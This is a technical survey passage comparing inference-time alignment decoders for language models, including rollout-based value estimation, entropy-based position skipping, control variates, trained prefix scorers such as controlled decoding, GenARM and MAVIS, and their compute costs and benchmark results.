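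| Decoder | Base-model calls | Reward-model calls | Minutes for 100 summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model alone | – | – | 2 |
| ARGS | 60 | 597 | 32 |
| Controlled decoding | 60 | 603 | 29 |
| CARDS | 305 | 33 | 17 |
| FaRMA | 53 | 53 | 5 |

Here CARDS takes about half as long as ARGS, whereas Xu and colleagues found it 11 times slower than ARGS. The call counts suggest that which method is faster depends on which calls the code handles efficiently, since ARGS makes many reward calls and CARDS makes many calls to the base model. ARGS takes 16 times as long as plain decoding in this table, but *ARGS* (2024), the paper that introduced it, reports only 1.9 times as long with a 2.7-billion-parameter model and, as here, ten candidates.

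Transfer Q's 130 seconds may therefore include a lot of avoidable overhead. At GenARM's speed, its 2,478 passes would take about 70 seconds, not counting reward calls. Better code could shorten the rest, but the passes have to run one after another.

### Shorter rollouts

Cutting rollouts short saves tokens and passes, and by Li's identity it also removes the variance that arises after the cut. But it introduces bias, because the judge then scores unfinished text.

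Suppose V = 0.5, 448 tokens remain, and the variance of 0.25 arises evenly along them. Eight full rollouts have a mean squared error of 0.25/8 = 0.031. The same number of tokens allows 56 rollouts of 64 tokens, whose average has a variance of 0.0006. These short rollouts are more accurate than the full ones if their bias is below 0.175. With just eight short rollouts, the bias must be below 0.16, so the other 48 add almost nothing. Once the rollouts are short, bias is the main source of error, so a decoder should keep N small to save tokens.

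A bias does harm only when it differs between candidates, as when a reward model gives high scores to confident openings whether or not the answer turns out right. Adding 0.2 to every estimate leaves the ranking unchanged, and in the next-token rule it multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels.

This fits the earlier results. Short rollouts were enough when Ji and colleagues scored text by its likelihood, but not when Transfer Q used an ordinary reward model.

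### Skipping positions where little can change

Many tokens are nearly certain, such as the second half of a long word. Li proves that these positions can't contribute much variance if rewards are between 0 and 1. The proof uses only the next-token probabilities that the model has already computed.

The advantage of token a is V(sa) − V(s). Since V(s) is itself an average over tokens that includes a, with weight p(a | s), the advantage can't exceed 1 − p(a | s) in size. A token with probability 0.99 can differ from the average by at most 0.01. The variance σ²(s) is the average squared advantage, so

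σ²(s) ≤ Σ p(a | s) · (1 − p(a | s))² ≤ Σ p(a | s) · (1 − p(a | s)) = 1 − Σ p(a | s)².

The last expression is the dispersion, the probability that two independent draws from the model give different tokens. If it is below the threshold for a critical fork, the decoder can skip the rollouts at that position.

In the Background's example, the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 give a dispersion of 0.42, while the actual variance is 0.034. The bound is loose because it allows for one token that always succeeds and another that always fails. The dispersion is also high when the model splits its probability between equally good wordings, even though the variance is then zero. Li therefore describes the test as a necessary condition that rollouts or a trained scorer must confirm.

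The test can skip a position where guidance would help a great deal. Suppose a token with probability 0.99 always leads to failure and one with probability 0.01 always leads to success. The dispersion is 0.0198, so a threshold of 0.02 skips the position, although picking the rare token would raise the success rate from 1% to 100%. Low dispersion means that the base model's own random choice rarely changes the result, but a token the model rarely picks could still improve it greatly.

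For the remaining positions, Li suggests about c²/τ rollouts, where τ is the variance threshold and c is the size of advantage to look for. With c = 0.2 and τ = 0.01, that is four rollouts. This number comes from a bound on how many draws it takes to find a good token. Measuring the token's value takes far more rollouts, about 50 per candidate to distinguish two success rates near one half that differ by 0.2. A smaller c lowers Li's number but raises the number of rollouts needed for an accurate comparison.

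Li's paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how many positions the test would skip in real text. If the test kept 20% of positions, spread evenly, the every-token schedule would still use as many tokens as about 4,100 plain responses. To match the block schedule's 290, the test would have to keep only about seven of the 512 positions.

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* tests a similar idea, with a trained scorer in place of rollouts. Its decoder computes the entropy of the next-token distribution, which measures how uncertain the next token is. When the entropy is above a threshold, the decoder reweights the ten most likely tokens by their predicted values. Otherwise, it samples from the base model.

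Guiding 20% to 80% of the tokens usually worked best, and guiding more than that brought no gain or made the text worse. The paper also tested choosing positions at random, by their place in the response, and by the model's attention patterns, but choosing by entropy gave the most consistent results. Random choice did worse, so the benefit doesn't come only from guiding fewer tokens.

Guiding about 20% of the tokens matched the quality of best-of-8, which the paper describes as roughly a fourfold reduction in compute (an overhead of 2 against 8). The 2 counts only the scorer's passes, and including the base model's pass brings the total to 3 passes per token. Best-of-8 takes 8 passes per token, or 16 if the scorer's reading of each response is also counted, so the reduction is between 2.7-fold and 5.3-fold.

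With the method added, best-of-N sampling reached the same quality with fewer responses. On an H200 GPU, this cut sampling time from 58.5 to 10.7 seconds with Qwen3-1.7B, and from 51.5 to 2.7 seconds with Llama-3.2-3B. Memory use roughly doubled, because the scorer has to be loaded alongside the base model.

The best entropy threshold was close to 1.0 across models and tasks. A choice between two tokens has an entropy of at most 0.69 nats (1 bit), so a decoder using this threshold gives no guidance where the model is considering just two tokens, as in the example with A and B. *Sparse Junction Steering* acknowledges that some low-entropy tokens have large effects later. Its results show that a decoder can miss these tokens and still do well on tests of harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. Missing them may do more harm in a mathematics problem whose answer depends on one plus or minus sign.

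An entropy test could save tokens in a rollout decoder and keep noisy estimates from overriding the base model's choices where there is little to gain. The experiments don't show how large either effect would be with rollouts.

### Dividing a budget among candidates

So far, every candidate has received the same number of rollouts. Wang, Li and colleagues derive a better way to divide them when a quick score already gives some idea of each candidate's chances. Candidate i receives nᵢ of the R rollouts, and the aim is to get at least one success.

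If the success rates were known, all R rollouts should go to the best candidate. When they are uncertain, repeated failures are evidence that the candidate is bad. Wang, Li and colleagues represent this with a beta distribution, whose mean wᵢ comes from the quick score and whose second parameter, κ, says how reliable the score is. After n failures, the chance that the next rollout succeeds is

κwᵢ / (κ + n).

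Each new rollout should go where this chance is highest, so the best division makes wᵢ/(κ + nᵢ) equal for all candidates, apart from rounding. If the means add up to 1, solving for nᵢ gives

nᵢ = (R + Kκ) · wᵢ − κ.

With 16 rollouts and two candidates whose means are 0.7 and 0.3, the formula gives the first candidate 12 rollouts and the second 4 when κ = 2. For a reliable score, with κ = 10, the split is about 15 and 1. As κ approaches zero, the split approaches one proportional to the scores, about 11 and 5.

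This rule is for finding a success, but a rollout decoder usually has to compare candidates. Li gives the next rollout to the candidate whose estimate has the largest standard error. In the Background's example, where A succeeds 20% of the time and B 60%, Li's rule would give A about 6 of 16 rollouts and B about 10. The variance of the difference between their estimates is then 0.050, the same as with an equal split, and the best possible split only lowers it to 0.0495. Dividing rollouts unevenly therefore gains almost nothing with two candidates, but with ten the decoder can save more by dropping the clearly bad ones early.

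Near-copies among the candidates also waste rollouts. If two of three equally good candidates express the same idea, dividing rollouts by score gives that idea two thirds of them. Wang, Li and colleagues correct for this with DORA, which measures how similar the candidates are in meaning and gives less weight to those that resemble others, so that each idea in this example gets half.

On the MATH500 problems, DORA solved 68.7% with 64 paths in 124 seconds, while REBASE, which divides rollouts by score alone, solved 67.4% with 256 paths in 490 seconds. The "rollouts" in these experiments are reasoning paths that a reward model scores at each step, so the experiments don't test how to divide rollouts when estimating a value. But a decoder that samples its K candidate blocks from one model will also get paraphrases, and could pool their rollouts instead of estimating the same value twice.

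The sampling budget can also vary along the response. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) sampled more candidates for the early blocks, for example 6, 3, 2 and 1 instead of 3 for each block, and scored the unfinished text with reward models. At equal budgets, this did better than an even schedule, and a schedule that favoured late blocks did worst. On grade-school mathematics, its win rate against the base model was 77.2% for Mistral-7B, compared with 53.7% for best-of-30, but for Pythia-6.9B it was 19.1%, compared with 21.7% for best-of-30.

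A rollout decoder uses more tokens on early blocks because their rollouts are longer. In the schedule with eight blocks, going from 8 to 16 rollouts per candidate at the first decision adds 35,840 tokens, more than all the rollouts at decisions five to seven use together. Quamar and colleagues ran no rollouts, so an extra candidate added the same number of tokens anywhere in the response.

### Using next-token probabilities to reduce variance

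At each step of a rollout, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, but the ordinary estimate doesn't use these probabilities. Re and colleagues use them to remove some of the noise without running more rollouts or introducing bias.

Their method starts from a potential φ, which can be any function that assigns a number to a prefix. For finished text, the reward takes its place. Let a rollout start at s and pass through the prefixes s₀ = s, s₁, s₂ and so on until it ends. The final reward is the starting potential plus all the changes along the way:

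r(y) = φ(s) + Σ [ φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ) ],

because the intermediate terms cancel. Each change depends on which token the model happened to draw. The average over all possible next tokens is

Bφ(sₜ) = Σ p(a | sₜ) · φ(sₜa),

where the end-of-text marker contributes its probability times the reward. Replacing every change by its average gives the new estimate:

V̂φ(s) = φ(s) + average over N rollouts of Σ [ Bφ(sₜ) − φ(sₜ) ].

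Each change has the same mean as its replacement, given the prefix, so the new estimate is unbiased for any choice of φ. If φ is the mean value V, then Bφ(sₜ) = φ(sₜ) at every position, all the terms in the sum are zero, and the estimate is exactly V(s). The ideal potential is thus the quantity that the decoder wants to know. (For the exponential value, put exp(r/β) in place of r, and the ideal potential becomes W.)

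A poor potential can increase the variance. Re and colleagues therefore also use the difference between the two estimates as a control variate, a quantity with a known mean of zero that one subtracts to cancel noise:

V̂ − α · (V̂ − V̂φ).

At α = 0 this is the ordinary average, and at α = 1 it is the new estimate. The variance is smallest when α equals the covariance of V̂ with the difference, divided by the variance of the difference. With that α, the variance is never higher than that of the ordinary average.

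In the Background's example, a single rollout from the prefix has a variance of 0.218, of which 0.034 comes from the choice between A and B. Suppose a scorer predicts 0.3 after A and 0.5 after B, when the true values are 0.2 and 0.6. Its average prediction is 0.36, so the correction adds 0.06 to the reward of a rollout through A and subtracts 0.14 from the reward of one through B. This lowers the variance by 12%, to 0.192. With α = 2, the variance falls to 0.184 and the choice of token adds no noise, because the potential only has to get the differences between tokens right up to a constant factor.

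Re and colleagues report their largest gains for scores that build up token by token, such as KL divergences, where the method was worth up to 17 times as many samples. A reward on the finished text has no such structure. Two of their experiments come closer to it:

- Estimating the probability that a detector flags a text as watermarked (carrying a hidden statistical pattern). The median variance fell by 36%.
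- Estimating how often stories from a very small language model fall into each of 64 bands of a readability index, using learned potentials. The median variance fell by 12% compared with an existing importance-sampling method.

Cutting the variance by 36% has the same effect as using 1.56 times as many rollouts, so eight rollouts would be as precise as 12.5 without the cut. With a 12% cut, eight are equivalent to about nine. In the readability experiment, averaging over only the last token cut the variance by 8%, because the last token can move a story into another band. Averaging over the last token would not help with a mathematics checker if the answer is complete before the text ends.

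The variance figures leave out the compute needed for Bφ, which requires the potential of every possible next token and could take tens of thousands of scorer calls per position. A scorer like that of Rashid and colleagues, which returns values for the whole vocabulary in one pass, would solve this, but it would need to run at every token of every rollout. With a 12% cut in variance, this saves compute only if a scorer pass uses less than 14% of the compute of a base-model pass. With a 36% cut, the limit is 56%.

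A decoder with such a scorer could also skip the rollouts and use the scorer's predictions directly. This takes far less compute, but any error in the scorer carries over to the decision. When the scorer is used as a control variate instead, its errors don't bias the estimate.

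## Comparisons with methods that avoid rollouts

A decoder can also estimate the value of a prefix without rollouts, either by scoring the unfinished text with a reward model trained on finished responses or by using a model trained to score prefixes. Both methods take far less computation per response than rollouts, but they can make errors that extra computation at decoding time doesn't reduce.

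### Scoring unfinished text with an ordinary reward model

ARGS, a decoder from 2024, uses the reward model as it is. In the form that Rashid and colleagues give, with the weight written as 1/β, the score of a candidate token a is

log p(a | s) + r(sa)/β.

The decoder takes the token with the highest score or samples according to the scores. Mudgal and colleagues use the same rule, but with V(sa) instead of r(sa).

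The reward r(sa) scores the text as if it ended there, whereas the value V(sa) is the average reward of the responses it could become. Reward-model training compares only finished responses, so a model can fit its training data perfectly and still give unfinished text arbitrary scores.

Qiu and colleagues tracked the score of a response about estimating a variance, sentence by sentence. The score fell by 6.1 points at a sentence that introduced a formula and ended in a colon, then regained 4.7 points over the next two lines, which gave the formula and began to explain the symbols. The low score makes sense for finished text, since a response shouldn't stop at a colon. But the base model was very likely to write the formula next, so the value of the prefix should have barely changed.

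### Does it help to cut at the end of a thought?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, argue that ordinary reward models stay accurate on unfinished text if it stops at the end of a complete idea. Their decoder, CARDS, finds these points from the entropy of the next token. A language model is usually confident in the middle of a phrase and uncertain at the start of a new one, so CARDS ends a segment when the entropy rises above a threshold. It then scores the text so far and accepts the new segment with probability

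min( 1, exp( (r − τ)/β ) ),

where τ is a target score that rises as the response gets longer. At their setting of β = 0.7, a segment that falls one point short of the target has a 24% chance. After a rejection, the base model writes another segment.

To support the idea, Li and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Llama reward model on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences between chatbot responses. When they cut the text at high-entropy points, the model's accuracy came closer to its accuracy on full responses than with fixed-length cuts. The partial scores also correlated more strongly with the final scores. (Nikulkov's reward model, which fell almost to chance on first halves, scored text cut at the midpoint, so that result doesn't test this idea.)

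Qiu and colleagues used the same reward model and entropy threshold but found barely any correlation between the score of the first third of a response and its final score. Cutting the response at the end of a segment raised the correlation only slightly. Both papers chart their correlations without giving the coefficients in the text, so readers can't compare the sizes directly.

Qiu and colleagues point to length as the difference, since they allowed 192 tokens and CARDS stops at 128. But a third of 192 tokens is 64, which is also half of 128, so the prefixes were not unusually long. The choice of prompts may matter more. Qiu and colleagues compared responses to a single prompt, while HH-RLHF contains many. Some prompts lead to higher scores than others, so pooling them raises the correlation. If the prompt accounts for half of the variance in final scores, a scorer that ignores the response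 and returns the prompt's average score has a correlation of 0.71 with the final score, but it would be useless to a decoder, which only compares continuations of one prompt.

A single-prompt test is therefore the right kind, but one prompt is a tiny sample, and a low correlation doesn't prove that the scorer is bad. Even the exact value V(s) doesn't predict the final reward perfectly, because the rest of the text is still random. For responses to one prompt,

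correlation of V(s) with r(y) = √( Var(V(s)) / Var(r) ).

In the Background's example, the choice between A and B accounts for 15% of the variance, so exact values after the first token correlate with the result at only 0.39. A fair test would compare partial scores with averages over many rollouts from the same prefix, which neither paper's correlation test does.

Li and colleagues go further and suggest that r(s) is approximately V(s) at the end of a segment. But they also found that longer prefixes of base-model text got higher scores on average, which is why the target τ rises. This is evidence against the approximation, because the average of V(s) over base-model text is the same at every position. The upward drift in scores cancels when all candidates have the same length, but CARDS compares segments of different lengths, so it may favour long ones.

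### Results with partial scores

The next table gives results for ARGS and CARDS on HH-RLHF prompts. The reward model that guided each decoder scored its responses, as did a second reward model and GPT-4, which used a scale of 1 to 10.

| Base model | Decoder | Guiding reward model | Other reward model | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 7B | Base model alone | 5.80 | 1.58 | 5.26 |
| Llama 7B | Best of 20 | 7.65 | – | 5.80 |
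| Llama 7B | ARGS | 7.85 | 2.94 | 5.82 |
| Llama 7B | CARDS | 8.30 | 3.89 | 6.28 |
| Mistral 7B | Base model alone | 5.05 | 6.05 | 7.05 |
| Mistral 7B | Best of 20 | 7.61 | – | 7.45 |
| Mistral 7B | ARGS | 8.85 | 2.05 | 7.57 |
| Mistral 7B | CARDS | 12.49 | 6.14 | 7.65 |

With Llama, CARDS improves on the base model according to all three judges. With Mistral, CARDS gains 7.4 points on the reward model it optimises but only 0.09 on the other, while ARGS gains 3.8 on the first and loses 4.0 on the second. GPT-4 still rates both decoders above the base model, so the guidance didn't ruin the text, but most of the gain on the guiding reward model was specific to that model.

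The cutting rule matters less than the entropy argument suggests. With Mistral, ending segments at full stops gave slightly better GPT-4 scores than the entropy rule (7.80 against 7.66), though it took about 55% more passes through the base model. This fits the idea that complete segments are easier to score, an explanation that doesn't require any special role for entropy.

Xu and colleagues, who developed neither decoder, ran a comparison against a DPO model. CARDS won 38% of comparisons and lost 54%, while ARGS won 24% and Transfer Q, with its 20-token rollouts, won 31%. Where the text stops therefore seems to affect how well an ordinary reward model scores it, and a few tokens of lookahead don't make up for stopping in the wrong place. Xu and colleagues also saw ARGS produce gibberish as responses got longer.

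### Training a scorer on rollouts

Controlled decoding (Mudgal et al.) moves the rollouts from decoding to training. The base model writes one response y to each training prompt, and the reward model r scores it. The scorer v learns to predict that reward from every prefix s of the response by minimising the squared error (v(s) − r(y))².

It may seem odd to train every prefix on the result of a single rollout, which can be far from V(s). The method works because the average squared error splits into two parts:

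average of (v(s) − r)² = (v(s) − V(s))² + Var(r given s).

The scorer can't change the second part, so the best it can do is to predict V(s). The noise in the labels averages out over similar prefixes if there is enough data. Mudgal and colleagues prove a version of this for gradient training. (With exp(r/β) as the label, the same argument gives W(s), but the labels are then much noisier when β is small.)

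They also tested a second kind of label, in which only finished text gets the true reward. For any other prefix, the label is the scorer's own prediction averaged over possible next tokens, Σ p(a | s) · v(sa). These labels contain less sampling noise, but an error in the prediction for a long prefix spreads to shorter ones.

The decoder can use the scorer at every token or on blocks. In the block version, the base model writes K candidate blocks, and the decoder keeps the one with the highest predicted value. The experiments used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, both as the base model and as the starting point for the scorer:

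- When the reward was simply the length of the response, block decoding with six candidates and the second kind of label matched best-of-50 sampling in both length and divergence from the base model. It used about an eighth of the tokens.
- On helpfulness and harmlessness, a larger model judged the responses. Guiding each token gave little improvement over the other methods. Guiding blocks gave a substantial one but fell short of best-of-N sampling, as it also did on summaries.
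- The scorer worked on other PaLM 2 models without retraining. On a version of the base model that had already gone through DPO, eight candidates were about as good as 32 on the original.

Length is an unusually easy reward to predict because every token written so far counts towards it. The other two tasks are closer to real use, and the scorers make visible errors on them. On 1,500 test pairs of finished responses, the reward model picked the preferred response 70.9% of the time, while the two scorers picked it 62.9% and 63.1% of the time. A finished response's value is its reward, so a perfect scorer would have matched the reward model. Mudgal and colleagues attribute the gap to noisy training data. The labels for finished text contain no rollout noise, so if this explanation is right, the noise must come from training the same network on shorter prefixes.

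### Should the value depend on the base model?

Rashid and colleagues object that a scorer based on the mean reward of the base model's continuations can rank the start of the best response below another prefix. In their example, the base model continues the first prefix to a response with reward 6 or one with reward −6, with equal probability, and always continues the second to a response with reward 4. The mean rewards are 0 and 4, so the scorer ranks the second prefix higher, even though only the first can lead to the best response. They conclude that a prefix's value shouldn't depend on the base model, and train their own scorer to predict the reward of the best possible continuation.

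The example shows a weakness of the mean value, but it doesn't rule out averages over the base model. The ranking by exponential value depends on β, with the first prefix ranking higher at β = 1 (about 202 against 55) and the second at β = 10 (1.49 against 1.19). A scorer that predicts the best continuation corresponds to β = 0, with no penalty for divergence.

### MAVIS: branching rollouts and repeated training

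*MAVIS* (Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) changes both the labels and the policy that produces them. It builds a tree of responses for each training prompt, with branches at random positions. It labels each finished response with its reward and each prefix with the average over its branches. It then trains a scorer on these labels, uses the scorer to guide the base model, collects a new tree from the guided model and trains again.

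The repetition addresses the objection of Rashid and colleagues. In the earlier example, with β = 0.1, every continuation of A earns 0.5 and B succeeds 30% of the time. The first round learns values of 0.5 and 0.3, which rank A higher. But the guided decoder also steers the tokens after B, and if a single later token decides success, it picks the right one almost every time. The penalty for diverging from the base model is 0.12, so the second round learns a value of 0.88 for B, which equals β log W(B) and ranks B higher.

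Carleton and colleagues prove that exact values never get worse from one round to the next. For text with at most T decisions, the first round gets the last decision right, the second gets the last two right, and so on, so T rounds are enough to get them all right. Carleton and colleagues used between one and four rounds. The match with β log W also requires the labels to include the KL penalty at the decoder's own β. They treat the penalty as optional and adjust it to reach a desired divergence.

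MAVIS used scorers of about a billion parameters to guide Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion. It got a higher average reward than PPO training in eight of ten comparisons, mostly at similar divergence. For example, it scored 2.31 against 2.10 on helpfulness with the 7B model. However, the test favours MAVIS because Carleton and colleagues kept adding rounds until it beat the baselines on the test prompts. When helpfulness and harmlessness had equal weight, a judge model chose MAVIS over PARM, a successor to GenARM, only 52% of the time.

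These comparisons don't separate the effect of the branching rollouts from that of the repeated rounds. The case for branching is that labels from single rollouts are noisy, especially early in a response. Averaging by itself doesn't help a scorer, however, because

The sum (v − r₁)² + (v − r₂)² equals 2 · (v − r̄)² plus a constant that does not depend on v, where r̄ is the average of r₁ and r₂.

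Training on two separate labels therefore has the same effect as training on their average with double weight. Branching does require fewer tokens per response. Two responses that share their first half take 1.5 times as many tokens as one response, instead of twice as many. Whether a second ending for the same prefix improves the scorer more than part of a new response would depend on how much data the scorer already has.

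### GenARM: token rewards from preference pairs

GenARM doesn't use rollouts even in training. Xu and colleagues start from pairs of finished responses in which people preferred one. They write the reward as the log-probability of the response under a second language model, π_r, so that it splits into one term per token:

r(y) = Σ log π_r(a | s), summed over the tokens of y.

Training raises the total for the preferred response relative to the other one. The decoder then samples each token with probability proportional to p(a | s) · π_r(a | s)^(1/β).

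Xu and colleagues prove that this form can express any reward, up to a constant for each prompt. The proof covers only whole responses. Even if training recovers every reward perfectly, the next-token rule isn't exact, because π_r(a | s) is proportional to the unweighted sum of exp(r) over all possible continuations of sa, while W(sa) weights each continuation by its probability under the base model.

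Suppose A and B are equally likely, and each has one good ending (reward 1) and one bad ending (reward 0). The base model writes the good ending 90% of the time after A and 10% after B. The unweighted sums are the same, so GenARM gives A and B probability 0.5 each, whereas the exact rule at β = 1 gives A 0.68. Low-temperature sampling differs from power sampling in the same way. A real scorer is not trained on every possible response, so its behaviour also depends on how it generalises from the training pairs.

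GenARM won 48% of comparisons with the DPO model and lost 45%. It beat ARGS by 65% to 26% and CARDS by 55% to 40%. When a 7B scorer guided a 70B model, it recovered more than 70% of the improvement that DPO training of the 70B model would have given. None of these tests includes rollouts to the end of the text, so they show only that a trained scorer beats partial scores and very short rollouts.

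### Sampling noise against systematic error

The error of a rollout estimate shrinks as N grows, but running a scorer repeatedly does not reduce its error. When choosing between two candidates, the relevant error is the one in the difference between their estimated values. For the earlier pair of tokens with success rates of 55% and 45%, a scorer whose error in this difference is typically 0.1 is as accurate as about 50 rollouts per candidate. A scorer whose error is typically 0.25 is as accurate as about eight.

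A moderately good scorer can therefore be as accurate as many rollouts, but its errors are less independent. With eight rollouts, the decoder picks the wrong token about 35% of the time, and the mistakes at different positions are independent. If a scorer ranks the two tokens wrongly, the decoder picks the wrong one every time it reaches that prefix, and the scorer probably makes the same mistake on similar prefixes. Small errors in one direction can build up over a response, as in the letter problem of Rohatgi and colleagues. Guidance also leads to text that the base model rarely writes, and the scorer has had little training on such text, whereas rollouts from it are still unbiased.

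### When does training pay?

A scorer needs a fixed number of training rollouts, F, while a rollout decoder needs K · N rollouts at each of D decisions in every response. If rollouts were the only cost, the two would break even after

n = F / (D · K · N)

responses. A fuller count includes the computation for fitting the scorer and running it:

n = (training rollouts + fitting) / (rollouts per response − scorer use per response),

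with everything measured in tokens processed.

Suppose a scorer as large as the base model trains once through 100,000 responses of 512 tokens. Generating the responses takes 51.2 million tokens. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as a forward pass, so generation and training together are equivalent to forward passes on about 205 million tokens. With ten candidates, the scorer then reads 5,120 tokens per response if it stores its results for the prefix. The alternative is eight rollouts per candidate with a checker that takes almost no computation.

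| Rollout schedule | Rollout tokens per response | Responses to break even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every token | 10.5 million | 20 |
| Every 64 tokens | 143,000 | 1,500 |
| Every 64 tokens, rollouts of 64 tokens | 36,000 | 6,700 |

A public chatbot would quickly exceed all three numbers. A test on the 500 MATH500 problems would justify training only in the first row. If training took four rounds, as it did for one objective in MAVIS, the middle number would rise to at least 6,000.

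The calculation holds only if the scorer is good enough to replace the rollouts. It also leaves out the option of training the language model itself, which may take no more computation. For two objectives with the 13B model, Carleton and colleagues needed about 19.3 GPU-hours to collect data and train the scorers, compared with just under 17 for PPO. With the scorers, they could change the weights of the objectives without retraining.

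### Where rollouts keep an advantage

Rollouts work immediately with a new reward, such as a test suite that a user has just written, while a scorer must first be trained for it. Carleton and colleagues point out that responses from the base model can be reused as training data after scoring them again. Later training rounds need fresh responses from the guided model.

Rollouts also handle combinations of rewards more reliably. MAVIS trains one scorer per objective and adds their predictions using the user's weights. This is exact for mean values, since the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, but not for the regularised values that MAVIS approaches through repetition. Suppose every continuation of A scores 0.6 on both of two objectives, while half of B's continuations score 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and the other half score the reverse. With equal weights,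 every continuation of B is worth 0.5, so A is better. But at β = 0.1, B's regularised value is 0.93 on each objective separately, because a decoder can steer towards either one. The weighted sum is then higher for B, although no continuation of B scores 1 on both objectives. Rollout methods avoid this problem because they apply the combined reward to each continuation directly.

A developer who relies on a scorer still needs rollouts to check it. Most of the published evidence on how well scorers predict the value of unfinished text is indirect. Mudgal and colleagues checked accuracy only on finished responses. Nguyen and colleagues trained a network to imitate rollouts, and it matched them in final accuracy, but this doesn't show how close its predicted values were to the rollout estimates. A direct check would compare the scorer's prediction for each prefix with the average reward over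 many rollouts from that prefix.

If the aim is only to know the scorer's average error, two rollouts per prefix are enough. For independent rewards r₁ and r₂ from the same prefix,

average of (v(s) − r₁) · (v(s) − r₂) = (v(s) − V(s))²,

because each factor has mean v(s) − V(s). Averaging the product over many prefixes gives the scorer's mean squared error with the rollout noise removed. With a 0-or-1 reward and values near one half, 10,000 prefixes would measure it to within about 0.0025, enough to detect a typical error of 0.1. That takes 20,000 rollouts, a fifth of the number used for training in the illustration above.
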